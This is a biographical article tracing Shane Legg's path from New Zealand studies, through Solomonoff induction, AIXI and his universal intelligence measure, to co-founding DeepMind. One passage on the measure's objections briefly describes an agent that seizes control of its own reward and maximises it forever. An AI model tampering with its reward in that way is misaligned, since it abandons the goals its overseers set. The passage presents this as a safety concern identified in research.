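# Shane Legg's career, from New Zealand to co-founding DeepMind

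## Studies in New Zealand and early work at AI companies, 1992–2002

Shane Legg is a New Zealand computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 and is now Chief AGI Scientist at its successor, Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, rather than one narrow task. Legg studied the theory of general-purpose learning machines well before DeepMind existed, when most researchers thought building them was an eccentric goal, and he has a good claim to having suggested the name AGI.

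### Waikato and Auckland

Legg studied for an honours degree in computing and mathematical sciences at the University of Waikato, in Hamilton. Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, an unofficial online copy of his CV, gives the dates as 1992 to 1995. Two of the computer scientists he worked with there, John Cleary and Ian Witten, specialised in text compression and had co-written a textbook on it. Compression is related to machine learning because a program has to find regularities in a file to shrink it, and can also use them to guess fairly well what comes next.

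Legg began publishing while still an undergraduate. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), his doctoral thesis, lists a 1994 conference paper with Tony Smith, Witten and Cleary on how to evaluate grammars inferred by computer. Two more papers followed in 1996, both in the proceedings of a conference on information, statistics and induction in science. Legg wrote one alone, on estimating linear regression models by a minimum-information criterion, and the other with his Waikato colleagues.

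In their joint paper *An MDL estimate of the significance of rules* (1996), Cleary, Legg and Witten addressed how to score a decision tree or a set of if-then rules produced by a learning program. The usual score is the percentage of cases the rules get right. This works well enough when the rules give one answer per case, but it is awkward when two rules conflict or no rule applies. They based their alternative on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which favours the model that allows the shortest total description: the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data once the model is known.

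Cleary and colleagues measured the second of those quantities. In information theory, an outcome to which a model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. A 50% prediction takes one bit. A 99% prediction takes about a seventieth of a bit if it comes true and more than six and a half bits if it fails, so misplaced confidence makes the score much worse. They tried their measure on rule sets from several learning programs and a large number of standard data sets. It agreed with percentage correct in restricted cases but disagreed substantially where rules made several predictions or none, and they argued that their measure was more reasonable there. They did not address the complexity of the rules themselves. The length of the model, which is the other half of the MDL principle, became central to Legg's next project.

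Legg moved to the University of Auckland for his master's degree, which he did under Cristian Calude, a mathematician who works on randomness and the limits of computation. Some accounts date his thesis, *Solomonoff Induction*, to 1996 and others to 1997. The university's own report series supports 1997, the year the thesis appeared as report 30 of Auckland's Centre for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science. Legg gives the same number and year in his doctoral bibliography. The 1996 date probably comes from the period of study, since Stackforce lists the master's as running from February 1996 to February 1997.

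### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out a general method for predicting sequences. An obituary by Gács and Vitányi, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (2011), credits him as the first inventor of some of the basic ideas of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes his method as joining that field to Bayesian statistics.

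Many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations, and how to choose among them is an old problem. Legg illustrates it with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people see the odd numbers and expect 9 next. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) gives the same first four numbers, because the product is zero for those values of n, and its fifth number is 33. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, which would include this strange formula. William of Ockham's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simpler hypothesis. Neither principle specifies how much more strongly to believe in 9 than in 33.

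Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis (the prior) by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a coin might be double-headed, double-tailed or fair, with equal prior probability on each. If it lands heads four times in a row, it can't be double-tailed. A fair coin had a 1/16 chance of producing that run and a double-headed coin was certain to, so the probability that the coin is fair is now 1/17, or about 6%.

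Equal priors work for three coins but not for an infinite list of hypotheses, because any equal positive probability, added infinitely many times, exceeds 1. Critics of Bayesian statistics also object that the choice of prior is subjective, at least when data are scarce. Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, which Legg says Bayesians would like because it would settle the matter once and for all.

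His hypotheses are computer programs. Any definite procedure that could have produced the observed sequence corresponds to a program that prints it, so the list of all programs covers every computable explanation. A program n bits long receives the weight 2^(−n), so each additional bit halves the weight. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007), a later Auckland master's thesis also supervised by Calude, explains this weight by supposing that we know nothing about a program. Each of its bits is then as likely to be 0 as 1, and the chance of producing a particular n-bit program by tossing a coin is 1/2^n. If every string of bits counted as a program, the 2^n programs of each length n would already use up a total weight of 1. The theory avoids this by using a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another.

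According to the summary in Alignment Forum's *Solomonoff induction*, the next step is to discard every program whose output is inconsistent with the observed data. The remaining programs keep their weights, which determine the probability of the next bit. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with the string x, then the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

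Suppose, for simplicity, that only two programs fit the sequence 010101. One is 10 bits long, keeps alternating, and predicts that the next bit will be 0. The other is 20 bits long, has an extra instruction that breaks the pattern at the seventh bit, and predicts 1. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−20), so the shorter program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, and the prediction 0 gets 1,024/1,025 of the total weight, or about 99.9%. This follows Ockham's razor by favouring the shorter program. It also follows Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the data, so if the next bit turns out to be 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight.

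The real calculation includes infinitely many programs, and several may print the same string. The shortest of these usually matters most. Its length is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, or K, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the idea independently. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a low K because a short loop can print it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because the shortest way to produce them is to write them out.

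If a program of length k generates the sequence, it always matches the data, so its weight 2^(−k) stays in the total and M(x) never falls below 2^(−k), however long x grows. M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that the method gave to each bit as it arrived. Taking logarithms shows that the total error of its predictions, measured in the −log₂ p bits described above, is at most k. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, the method can assign the true next bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times. Hay states the general result that the total error on a computable sequence is no more than the sequence's complexity. A similar argument shows that no computable predictor can outperform the method by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that predictor's complexity.

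These guarantees are weaker for short sequences, because program length depends on the programming language. A contrived language could make "keep alternating" long and something bizarre short. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length, so their two measures of complexity never differ by more than a constant. That constant matters little for long sequences, but it can easily outweigh six bits of data. Hay thought the method would do well on sequences of around a million bits; a week's weather would be too short, but the temperature and pressure readings across a country would probably be long enough.

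The larger difficulty is that no computer, however fast, can carry out the method. To discard the programs that contradict the data, one has to know what each of them prints. One can run them all side by side, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight to the total whenever it prints 010101. The total then rises towards the true value of M. But at any moment many programs are still running and have printed nothing yet, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually finish (the halting problem). A short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might then print 0101011 and outweigh everything counted so far, or it might never print anything. There is therefore never a guarantee of how close the running total is to M.

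### What the thesis contributed

Solomonoff's method was more than thirty years old when Legg took up the subject, and Solomonoff had published the main theorem on how fast it learns in 1978. Later uses of Legg's thesis suggest that it was valuable mainly as a careful explanation of a scattered and difficult theory. Hay lists it with Solomonoff's works and the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi as containing results similar to his own. Legg reused only small parts of it in his doctoral thesis, in the chapter that introduces the theory to non-specialists.

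It also had readers outside the university. A 2011 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, recommends the text to anyone wondering whether a human reasoner could outdo Solomonoff's method if the universe turned out to be uncomputable. (A computable reasoner could not outdo it by more than a constant.) The text doesn't answer that question directly, but the poster valued its technical detail, such as the difference between a measure and a semimeasure. A measure is an ordinary probability distribution, in which the chances of a 0 and a 1 add up to 1. With Solomonoff's M they add up to slightly less, because some programs print 010101 and then nothing more. Those programs count towards M(010101) but not towards the chance of a 0 or a 1 coming next. This shortfall causes much of the difficulty in proving things about the method.

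Legg and Calude returned to the limits of computation in a 2000 book chapter with Helmut Jürgensen on "finitely refutable" mathematical problems. These are statements which, if false, have a counterexample that a finite search would find. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can check the even numbers in turn and stop at the first counterexample, so the conjecture is true if and only if the program never stops. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which gives some idea of what a computer would have to do to run Solomonoff's method.

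### Freightways, Webmind and Adaptive AI

Legg worked in industry before starting a doctorate. According to Stackforce, he was an analyst programmer at Freightways Information Services in Auckland from January 1997 to January 1999, and joined Webmind as a senior software engineer in September 1999. Webmind was a New York start-up led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It aimed to build a thinking machine with broad abilities and hoped to fund the research by selling software for financial prediction and text analysis. Its money ran out in 2001, after the dot-com crash, and Legg's job ended that May. Goertzel confirms in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Legg had worked for him. Neither source mentions which part of the system Legg worked on, so it is hard to judge how much the job shaped his later ideas. It did bring him into a small circle of people who were openly trying to build general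 AI, which almost nobody at a university was doing.

Peter Voss, another member of that circle, was an entrepreneur in the Los Angeles area whose company, Adaptive AI, had the same goal. Legg later included Voss's definition of intelligence in a collection of definitions. Voss's definition requires a highly adaptive system that can acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills by itself and improve its own abilities through self-directed learning.

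Legg may well have worked at Voss's company, Adaptive AI, in 2002, but the evidence is thin. Stackforce lists his employer from January to October 2002 as "Adaptive intelligence inc.", in Wellington, New Zealand, where he was again a senior software engineer. The name is close to that of Voss's firm, the date and the line of work would fit, and a programmer could have worked for a Californian company from Wellington. But the entry does not mention Voss, and press coverage has described Adaptive Intelligence as a big data firm, which does not sound like Adaptive AI.

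### The name "artificial general intelligence"

In about 2002 Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not excited by it and felt it lacked the "pizazz" of a term like "Artificial Life", but he liked none of the other suggestions more, and it became the book's title.

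Another candidate was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that it implied everyone else's systems were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting, and that philosophers already used the phrase for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Pei Wang, another researcher in the discussion, preferred "general artificial intelligence". An argument for Legg's "artificial general intelligence" was that it kept "general intelligence" together, as psychologists do when they talk about the g factor, the statistical tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

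Goertzel also saw weaknesses in the term he adopted. He pointed out that no real system is completely general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg spent a good part of the following years on the second problem, in his doctoral work on measuring machine intelligence.

In both of the accounts above, Goertzel credits Legg alone with suggesting the name. Some years later he was less sure, and said that either Legg or Voss had suggested it and that perhaps both believed they had invented the term. The earlier accounts probably deserve more weight because they are closer to the event, though Goertzel's memory is not perfect in those either. They disagree about whether he first met a particular man at a conference in 2009 or at one in 2010.

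Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before Legg or Goertzel, in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks. Goertzel learned of this only a few years after he had chosen the title of his book. Gubrud's use was the earliest that Goertzel knew of, but it was a passing mention, and nothing in Goertzel's accounts suggests that Legg had seen it. The term spread through the book and Goertzel's use of it.

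## Doctorate in Lugano and a measure of machine intelligence, 2003–2008

### IDSIA and Marcus Hutter

Legg returned to university for a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano in Switzerland. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had trained in physics and computer science in Munich and began research at the institute in 2000, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. Hutter was working on a theory of intelligent agents that extended Solomonoff induction, the subject of Legg's master's thesis, so Legg already knew much of the mathematics. They were publishing together by 2004, and in June 2008 Legg looked back on four years at the institute.

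The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the work with two grants. In his acknowledgements, Legg thanked it for supporting "blue-sky research" that many funding agencies would have turned down.

Accounts differ on who supervised Legg's doctorate. *Shane Legg is among the TIME 100 most influential people in AI* (2023), a news item from USI, the university in Lugano, names only Jürgen Schmidhuber, an IDSIA researcher. But the thesis names Hutter as supervisor, and the university's notice of Legg's defence on 17 June 2008 lists Hutter as research advisor and Schmidhuber as co-advisor. By then Hutter had moved to the Australian National University in Canberra.

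Legg wrote the whole text of *Machine Super Intelligence*, but many of its ideas came from joint work. In the preface he states, chapter by chapter, which parts were his and which were Hutter's.

### From predicting to acting

Solomonoff's method only makes predictions, and its predictions do not affect what happens next. That is enough for tracking the planets, but a chess player also has to choose moves, and each move changes the rest of the game.

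The thesis therefore uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In each cycle the agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody explains the task to it, so it has to discover which actions lead to reward, much as a dog does when its owner rewards it for a trick.

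One of Legg's examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing zero or two each wins a quarter of the time, so the agent should always guess one. If the coins might be biased, a better agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess when the evidence is strong enough.

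The timing of rewards also matters. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 in every cycle, while another spends 90 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.1, and then earns 1 per cycle. The first agent leads 50 to 19 after 100 cycles but trails 500 to 919 after 1,000. Researchers usually deal with this by choosing a discount, which sets how much less a later reward is worth.

If an agent knows exactly how its environment behaves, it can in principle find the best action by considering every possible future. Leaving out discounts, the most reward it can expect after a history h is

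V(h) = max_a Σ_x μ(x | h, a) · [r + V(hax)]

Here a is an action, and x is what the agent perceives next, including the reward r. The environment is μ, and μ(x | h, a) is the probability that it responds with x. For each action, the agent averages over the possible responses, counting both the immediate reward and the most reward it could expect afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest average.

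A real agent doesn't know μ. In the late 1990s Hutter solved this problem in theory, as Solomonoff had for prediction, by replacing μ with a mixture of all computable environments. Each environment has weight 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. As the resulting agent, AIXI, gains experience, it gives less weight to environments that predicted that experience badly, and it plans its actions using the updated mixture. AIXI is entirely Hutter's invention, and Legg's chapter introduces it to readers who found Hutter's own accounts too mathematical.

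Guarantees are harder to obtain for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor because an agent's mistakes can be permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, with no way back. AIXI has to guess, as does any other agent that hasn't been there before. Learning can also be slow. If only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward, ten bits are enough to specify which one, but an agent has to try about 500 wrong buttons on average before finding it.

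Hutter proved the more limited result that if some agent can eventually learn to behave optimally throughout a class of environments, a version of AIXI built for that class can too. This left open which classes allow such learning. Legg worked out how the commonly studied types of environment are related and showed that many of them do, typically because an agent in them can recover from its early mistakes. The result applies only in the long run, and for most of these classes nobody knew how long the learning would take.

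### The universal intelligence measure

Hutter had also defined an ordering of agents, with AIXI at the top. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes its measure as a derivative of that ordering, though Legg and Hutter reached it from the opposite direction, starting with definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers. Legg had gathered what seemed to be the largest collection of such definitions. Most involved an individual pursuing a goal in surroundings they did not fully know. The thesis condenses them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

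The formula expresses that sentence mathematically:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and its score is Υ (the Greek letter upsilon). V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the score finite and removes the need to choose a discount. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. According to the preface, this specific formulation was Legg's.

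For example, if there were only two environments, with complexities of 5 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other gets a total of 0.9/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.028. An agent that scores 0.5 and 1.0 gets about 0.017. The second agent has a higher plain average, 0.75 against 0.5, but its weighted total is lower because the simpler environment counts 32 times as much.

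IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. By this measure, it is less intelligent than a program that can only learn to continue 0000… and 1111…, because those sequences have much shorter descriptions than chess. Legg accepted that this was counterintuitive, but argued that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any person who can play chess can also recognize a row of zeros. He also thought that, on this view, AI had gone backwards as researchers turned from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones.

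The measure gives more natural results for simple learning programs. Legg compared an agent that acts at random with one that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after each observation. The second usually scores higher. An agent that remembers two steps instead of one does better still, and so does one that looks ahead. Legg illustrated looking ahead with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom brings a small reward in every cycle and climbing brings none until the agent slides down. An agent that considers only its next reward never chooses to climb. AIXI, adjusted to work without discounting future rewards, has the highest possible score by construction. Legg did not know how well a person would score, and suspected that the result might be low.

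### Objections to the measure

ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Legg, Shane*, dates the first short paper on the measure to 2005. Legg and Hutter then presented it at several conferences. According to Legg, the most common criticism was that an equation for intelligence was obviously wrong. He describes chasing one critic, who would not explain why, out of a conference centre and down the street. The next most common criticism, he says, was that it was obviously right and everybody already knew it.

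Some critics object that the formula measures only behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, which most people would not call intelligent. Legg replied that if a machine really succeeds across a huge range of environments, he does not care how. That is a reasonable position for someone who wants to build useful machines, but it does not address Block's question of whether intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behaviour.

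A more practical problem is that nobody can calculate the score, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg answered that he had offered a definition, not a test, and compared it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. No finite set of checks can confirm that, so statisticians use the checks they have. A practical test of intelligence could sample environments at random and use a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg helped to build a test of this kind in 2011. The comparison with randomness is a good defence of the definition, but the formula alone still can't rank two real systems.

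The choice of programming language is more troublesome because it affects the definition itself. Suppose that in another language the two environments in the example above swap complexities. The first agent's score falls to about 0.004 and the second's rises to about 0.032, so their order reverses. Legg conceded that this can happen, but he expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the language was simple. He had no proof of this, and he acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right language. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggested letting agents keep what they learn from one test environment to the next, so that a clever agent could adapt to whatever language the tester had picked.

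The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, dispute the preference for simplicity. They welcome judging intelligence by decisions made in a wide range of environments, but they find "simplicity" too vague for such an important role and know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They note that machine learning does have arguments for preferring simple models, but these concern how much computation the models need and how well they predict new data, and do not assume that the world is simple.

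Kolmogorov complexity answers part of the first complaint, since it defines simplicity exactly once someone has chosen a language. The second complaint is harder to answer. Legg pointed out that an infinite list of environments cannot all have equal weight, which shows that the weights must shrink eventually, but not that they should halve with each added bit of complexity. He also pointed out that standard intelligence tests already reward people for finding the simplest pattern. The measure therefore agrees with how psychologists test people, which is some support for calling it a measure of intelligence. Neither point shows that an agent with a high score would do well in the actual world.

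Legg also noticed a problem with reward that later became important in AI safety. The formula assumes that rewards come from the environment. If an agent fully controlled its own reward, its best strategy would be to give itself the maximum forever, which Legg compared to a person taking the perfect drug. He thought a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that evaluates the state of the world and rewards the agent, but he kept the simpler version for the thesis.

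### Limits on computable predictors

AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor are both uncomputable, so Legg asked how close a real program could come to them. He counted a program as able to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. The main results in his thesis chapter on this question are his alone. He credited a colleague, Alexey Chernov, with persuading him to turn a few short proofs into a full paper, and called that the turning point of his thesis.

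No program can predict every computable sequence. For any predictor, one can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by repeatedly taking its prediction for the next bit and writing down the opposite. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program able to predict all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of about n bits or more. Legg also proved that such programs exist and need to be only slightly longer than n bits.

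The other main result is that, for large n, no specific predictor can be proved to handle every sequence of up to n bits, even though such predictors exist. This resembles Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that a specific predictor handles all these sequences, and then print that predictor. The program would be short, because it needs only the rules of the proof system, which have a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor that, by the earlier result, has no short description. So for large n the search must fail, which means that no such proof exists. Legg put the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of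 language and proof system.

He concluded that work on very general prediction programs must at some point become mainly experimental. That may well be true, but these theorems are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A complexity of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes, which is tiny for a program. The problematic sequences are also extremely slow to compute. Legg himself proved that one short, fixed predictor will eventually learn any sequence whose nth bit a program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps. Practical data would almost certainly meet that condition, although the predictor in his proof would be far too slow to use.

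### A learning rule without a hand-set rate

Another chapter began as an attempt to scale AIXI down and ended with an improvement to an existing method. Temporal difference learning estimates how much reward will follow from each state an agent can be in. After moving from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before. γ is the discount, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a state has an estimated value of 4, and the agent receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the reward plus the discounted value of the new state is 5.5, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.15. If α is too high, the estimates never settle, and if it is too low, they take a long time to become accurate.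 Programmers usually find a good α by trial and error.

Hutter had derived several alternatives in unpublished handwritten notes. Legg checked the proofs and chose the most promising alternative. It starts from the estimates that would minimise the squared error on the rewards received, and derives from them a separate learning rate for each move between states. The rate depends on how often and how recently the agent has visited the states involved. Broadly, the more often it has visited a state, the less any single visit changes the estimate.

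Legg programmed the rule and tested it against the standard method. On a chain of 51 states, it clearly beat fixed learning rates. Rates that shrank over time came much closer after he tuned them by hand, but still did not beat it. In a third set of tests, the rewards changed every 5,000 steps. The new rule again did well overall, though it was weaker for part of the first phase, which he could not explain.

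He also built the rule into two reinforcement learning programs and tested them on a grid of 7 by 10 squares, where the agent has to reach a goal while a wind blows it off course. One eventually performed much better than the best version of its standard counterpart that he could produce, although it learned a little more slowly at first and each step took about 1.7 times as long. The other was only modestly better. These were very small problems, and there was no proof that the estimates would always converge to the right values. The paper appeared in 2007 with Hutter as first author.

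### The final chapter

Legg wrote the last chapter alone and had not published any of it before. He called the thesis title deliberately provocative, because superintelligent machines were a nearly taboo subject among researchers. He argued only that nobody could rule out someone building one, and that the consequences would be so large that even a small probability justified serious thought.

Legg argued that such machines are possible because the brain is itself a physical machine, built under tight limits. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire at most a few hundred times a second. For the wires on a microchip, Legg gave figures of 300 million metres per second and 4 billion cycles per second. Machines already fly higher and move faster than any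 animal, and he saw no reason why intelligence should be different. He added that such a machine might be possible in principle but too difficult for people to design.

Legg discussed three routes to machine intelligence. Researchers might find an efficient version of a theory like AIXI, but such breakthroughs are impossible to predict. They might copy the brain, concentrating on the neocortex, the layered outer part that handles language, planning and the senses. The neocortex has much the same structure throughout, which suggests that one general learning mechanism carries out most of its functions. Legg cited an experiment in which scientists rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that part learned to process them. Researchers might also evolve intelligent programs, perhaps using the universal intelligence measure to decide which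 ones survive.

He estimated the computing power required for the second route. The human cortex has about 10^14 connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which makes 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 reached 10^15, and Legg expected machines ten times faster within a few years. He thought the wait would be about ten years if the estimate was a hundred times too low. He called the figure crude and noted that some neuroscientists thought it too high and others too low. The estimate also covers only hardware, and a fast enough computer would be of little use without the right software.

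In the closing pages, Legg asked whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He took up the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than people at every such task could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Humans dominate the earth through intelligence rather than strength or speed, and Legg found it hard to imagine what would happen if something far more intelligent appeared. He thought the result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", but did not say which was more likely.

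He recommended starting early. He argued that technology tends to advance in leaps while ethics follows slowly, and that people had debated even the equality of the sexes for centuries. If researchers waited until intelligent machines looked imminent, it would be too late to think the issues through. He wrote that if anything ever came close to absolute power, a superintelligent machine would, and that power is neither good nor evil but "amplifies intention". He offered no technical proposal in the chapter for making such a machine safe, but he pointed to people who were looking for one, chiefly at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI). Nick Hay, whose Auckland thesis had also dealt with Solomonoff's theory, was studying whether AIXI could help to analyse the safety of intelligent machines.

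## From a London research post to the sale of DeepMind, 2008–2014

### From finance to neuroscience

After his doctorate, Legg took a postdoctoral position in finance at the University of Lugano. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* lists the job but doesn't describe the research. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated but may be from about this time, Legg told Despres that he was interested in how cognitive bias affects financial markets, as well as in learning algorithms and the safety of advanced AI.

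By 2009 Legg had moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL), where he was supervised by Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist who had suggested an improvement to his intelligence measure. Legg was looking for clues about how to design an AGI. In a blog post that December, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he argued that each fact about how the brain learns narrows a set of possible designs that is known to include a working one.

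His main example was reinforcement learning. The brain appears to use a form of temporal difference learning, the method he and Hutter had worked on in Lugano, although many people had told him over the years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. Dayan had studied dopamine's role in this kind of learning. Roughly speaking, dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, which is the quantity in brackets in the update rule. Legg also saw a clue in the brain's ability to switch between two ways of choosing. A commuter who turns left at the bank out of habit relies on a stored value for that turn, and needs to consult a mental map only when the road is closed.

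The cortex was a harder problem, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would understand it well enough to help AGI designers for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would instead produce networks that could do the cortex's job, and he planned to spend most of 2010 on that question. The guess was roughly right, although several of the methods he listed played little part in what followed. He made the broader case for learning from the brain in a March 2010 seminar. Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010) advertised the seminar as offering design insights for AGI.

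In the December post, Legg also forecast that roughly human-level AGI would most likely arrive in 2025, with an average estimate of 2028 and a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a reader, asked how Legg could be so confident when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing power together, and that those he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample, which leaves his narrow range poorly supported.

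He was also warning audiences about the consequences. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a lecture Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common, and researchers would have strong learning algorithms and understand the brain's reward system fairly well. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get time on the largest supercomputers, but nobody would have a practical theory of how to make it safe.

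### Meeting Hassabis

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009. Hassabis had been a chess master at 13 and a professional games programmer at 17, had founded a games studio that closed in 2005, and had then earned a doctorate in neuroscience at UCL. TIME describes them only as two researchers who met at the university. In Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), they meet at a lecture on the dangers of AI, according to TBPN Digest's report of an interview with Mallaby, *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). A summary of the book, tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), places the meeting at the Gatsby Unit.

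These accounts are compatible. In 2009, Legg gave a talk at the unit on the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines would bring change too fast to foresee. A meeting there would fit all the accounts. Neither summary identifies the event, so it could also have been the Birkbeck lecture.

The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's family. He had left Oxford at 19, helped found a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, advised the Mayor of London on human rights, and worked as a conflict resolution consultant. He had no technical training. Hassabis brought a theory of intelligence drawn from neuroscience and experience running a company. Legg brought the mathematics of general agents and the most developed view of the risks. Suleyman knew how institutions worked and how to negotiate with them.

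### A company instead of a university

Hassabis wanted a research institute that was a company only in legal form, as tianpan.co puts it, and he wanted it in London, away from investors who expected quick products. Legg had his own reasons to look outside universities. He wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the subject out of their papers because they feared academic colleagues would take them for cranks. A company could state its goal openly and, if it found the right investors, hire a large team to pursue it.

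DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute, the research group whose safety work Legg had praised in his thesis. Thiel was one of the main donors to the institute, which ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, helped the founders reach Thiel.

Hassabis had about a minute with Thiel at a party at Thiel's home in August 2010, around the time of the summit. Knowing that Thiel had played chess, he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but move in completely different ways. According to Business Insider, which cites *The New York Times*, Thiel met all three founders the next day. In a conversation reported by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the plan they were pitching to investors that year was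 to first solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else.

Business Insider reports that Thiel invested about $2.25 million, while tianpan.co reports £1.4 million, converted to $1.85 million. These are probably the same sum, because the pound was worth about $1.60 in late 2010, making £1.4 million about $2.24 million. The $1.85 million figure looks like a conversion at a later exchange rate.

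September 2010 is the best founding date for DeepMind as a legal company, although the founders were already seeking money for it in August. CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that the company was incorporated as Friars 2022 Limited on 23 September and took the name DeepMind on 15 November. Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* treats the second date as the official launch. The official register entry, Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, lists Hassabis as a director from 7 December.

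Legg seems most likely to have begun full time at DeepMind in late 2010 or early 2011. He was still at the Gatsby Unit in March 2010. A paper he published in 2011 lists DeepMind as his only affiliation, but its acknowledgements include the Swiss National Science Foundation, which had awarded him a postdoctoral grant, so the grant may have overlapped with his first months at the company.

Legg was chief scientist from the start. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it could be. Many found this "completely bonkers", but he wanted to see how comfortable they were thinking about things well beyond the current state of the art.

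### A runnable test of intelligence

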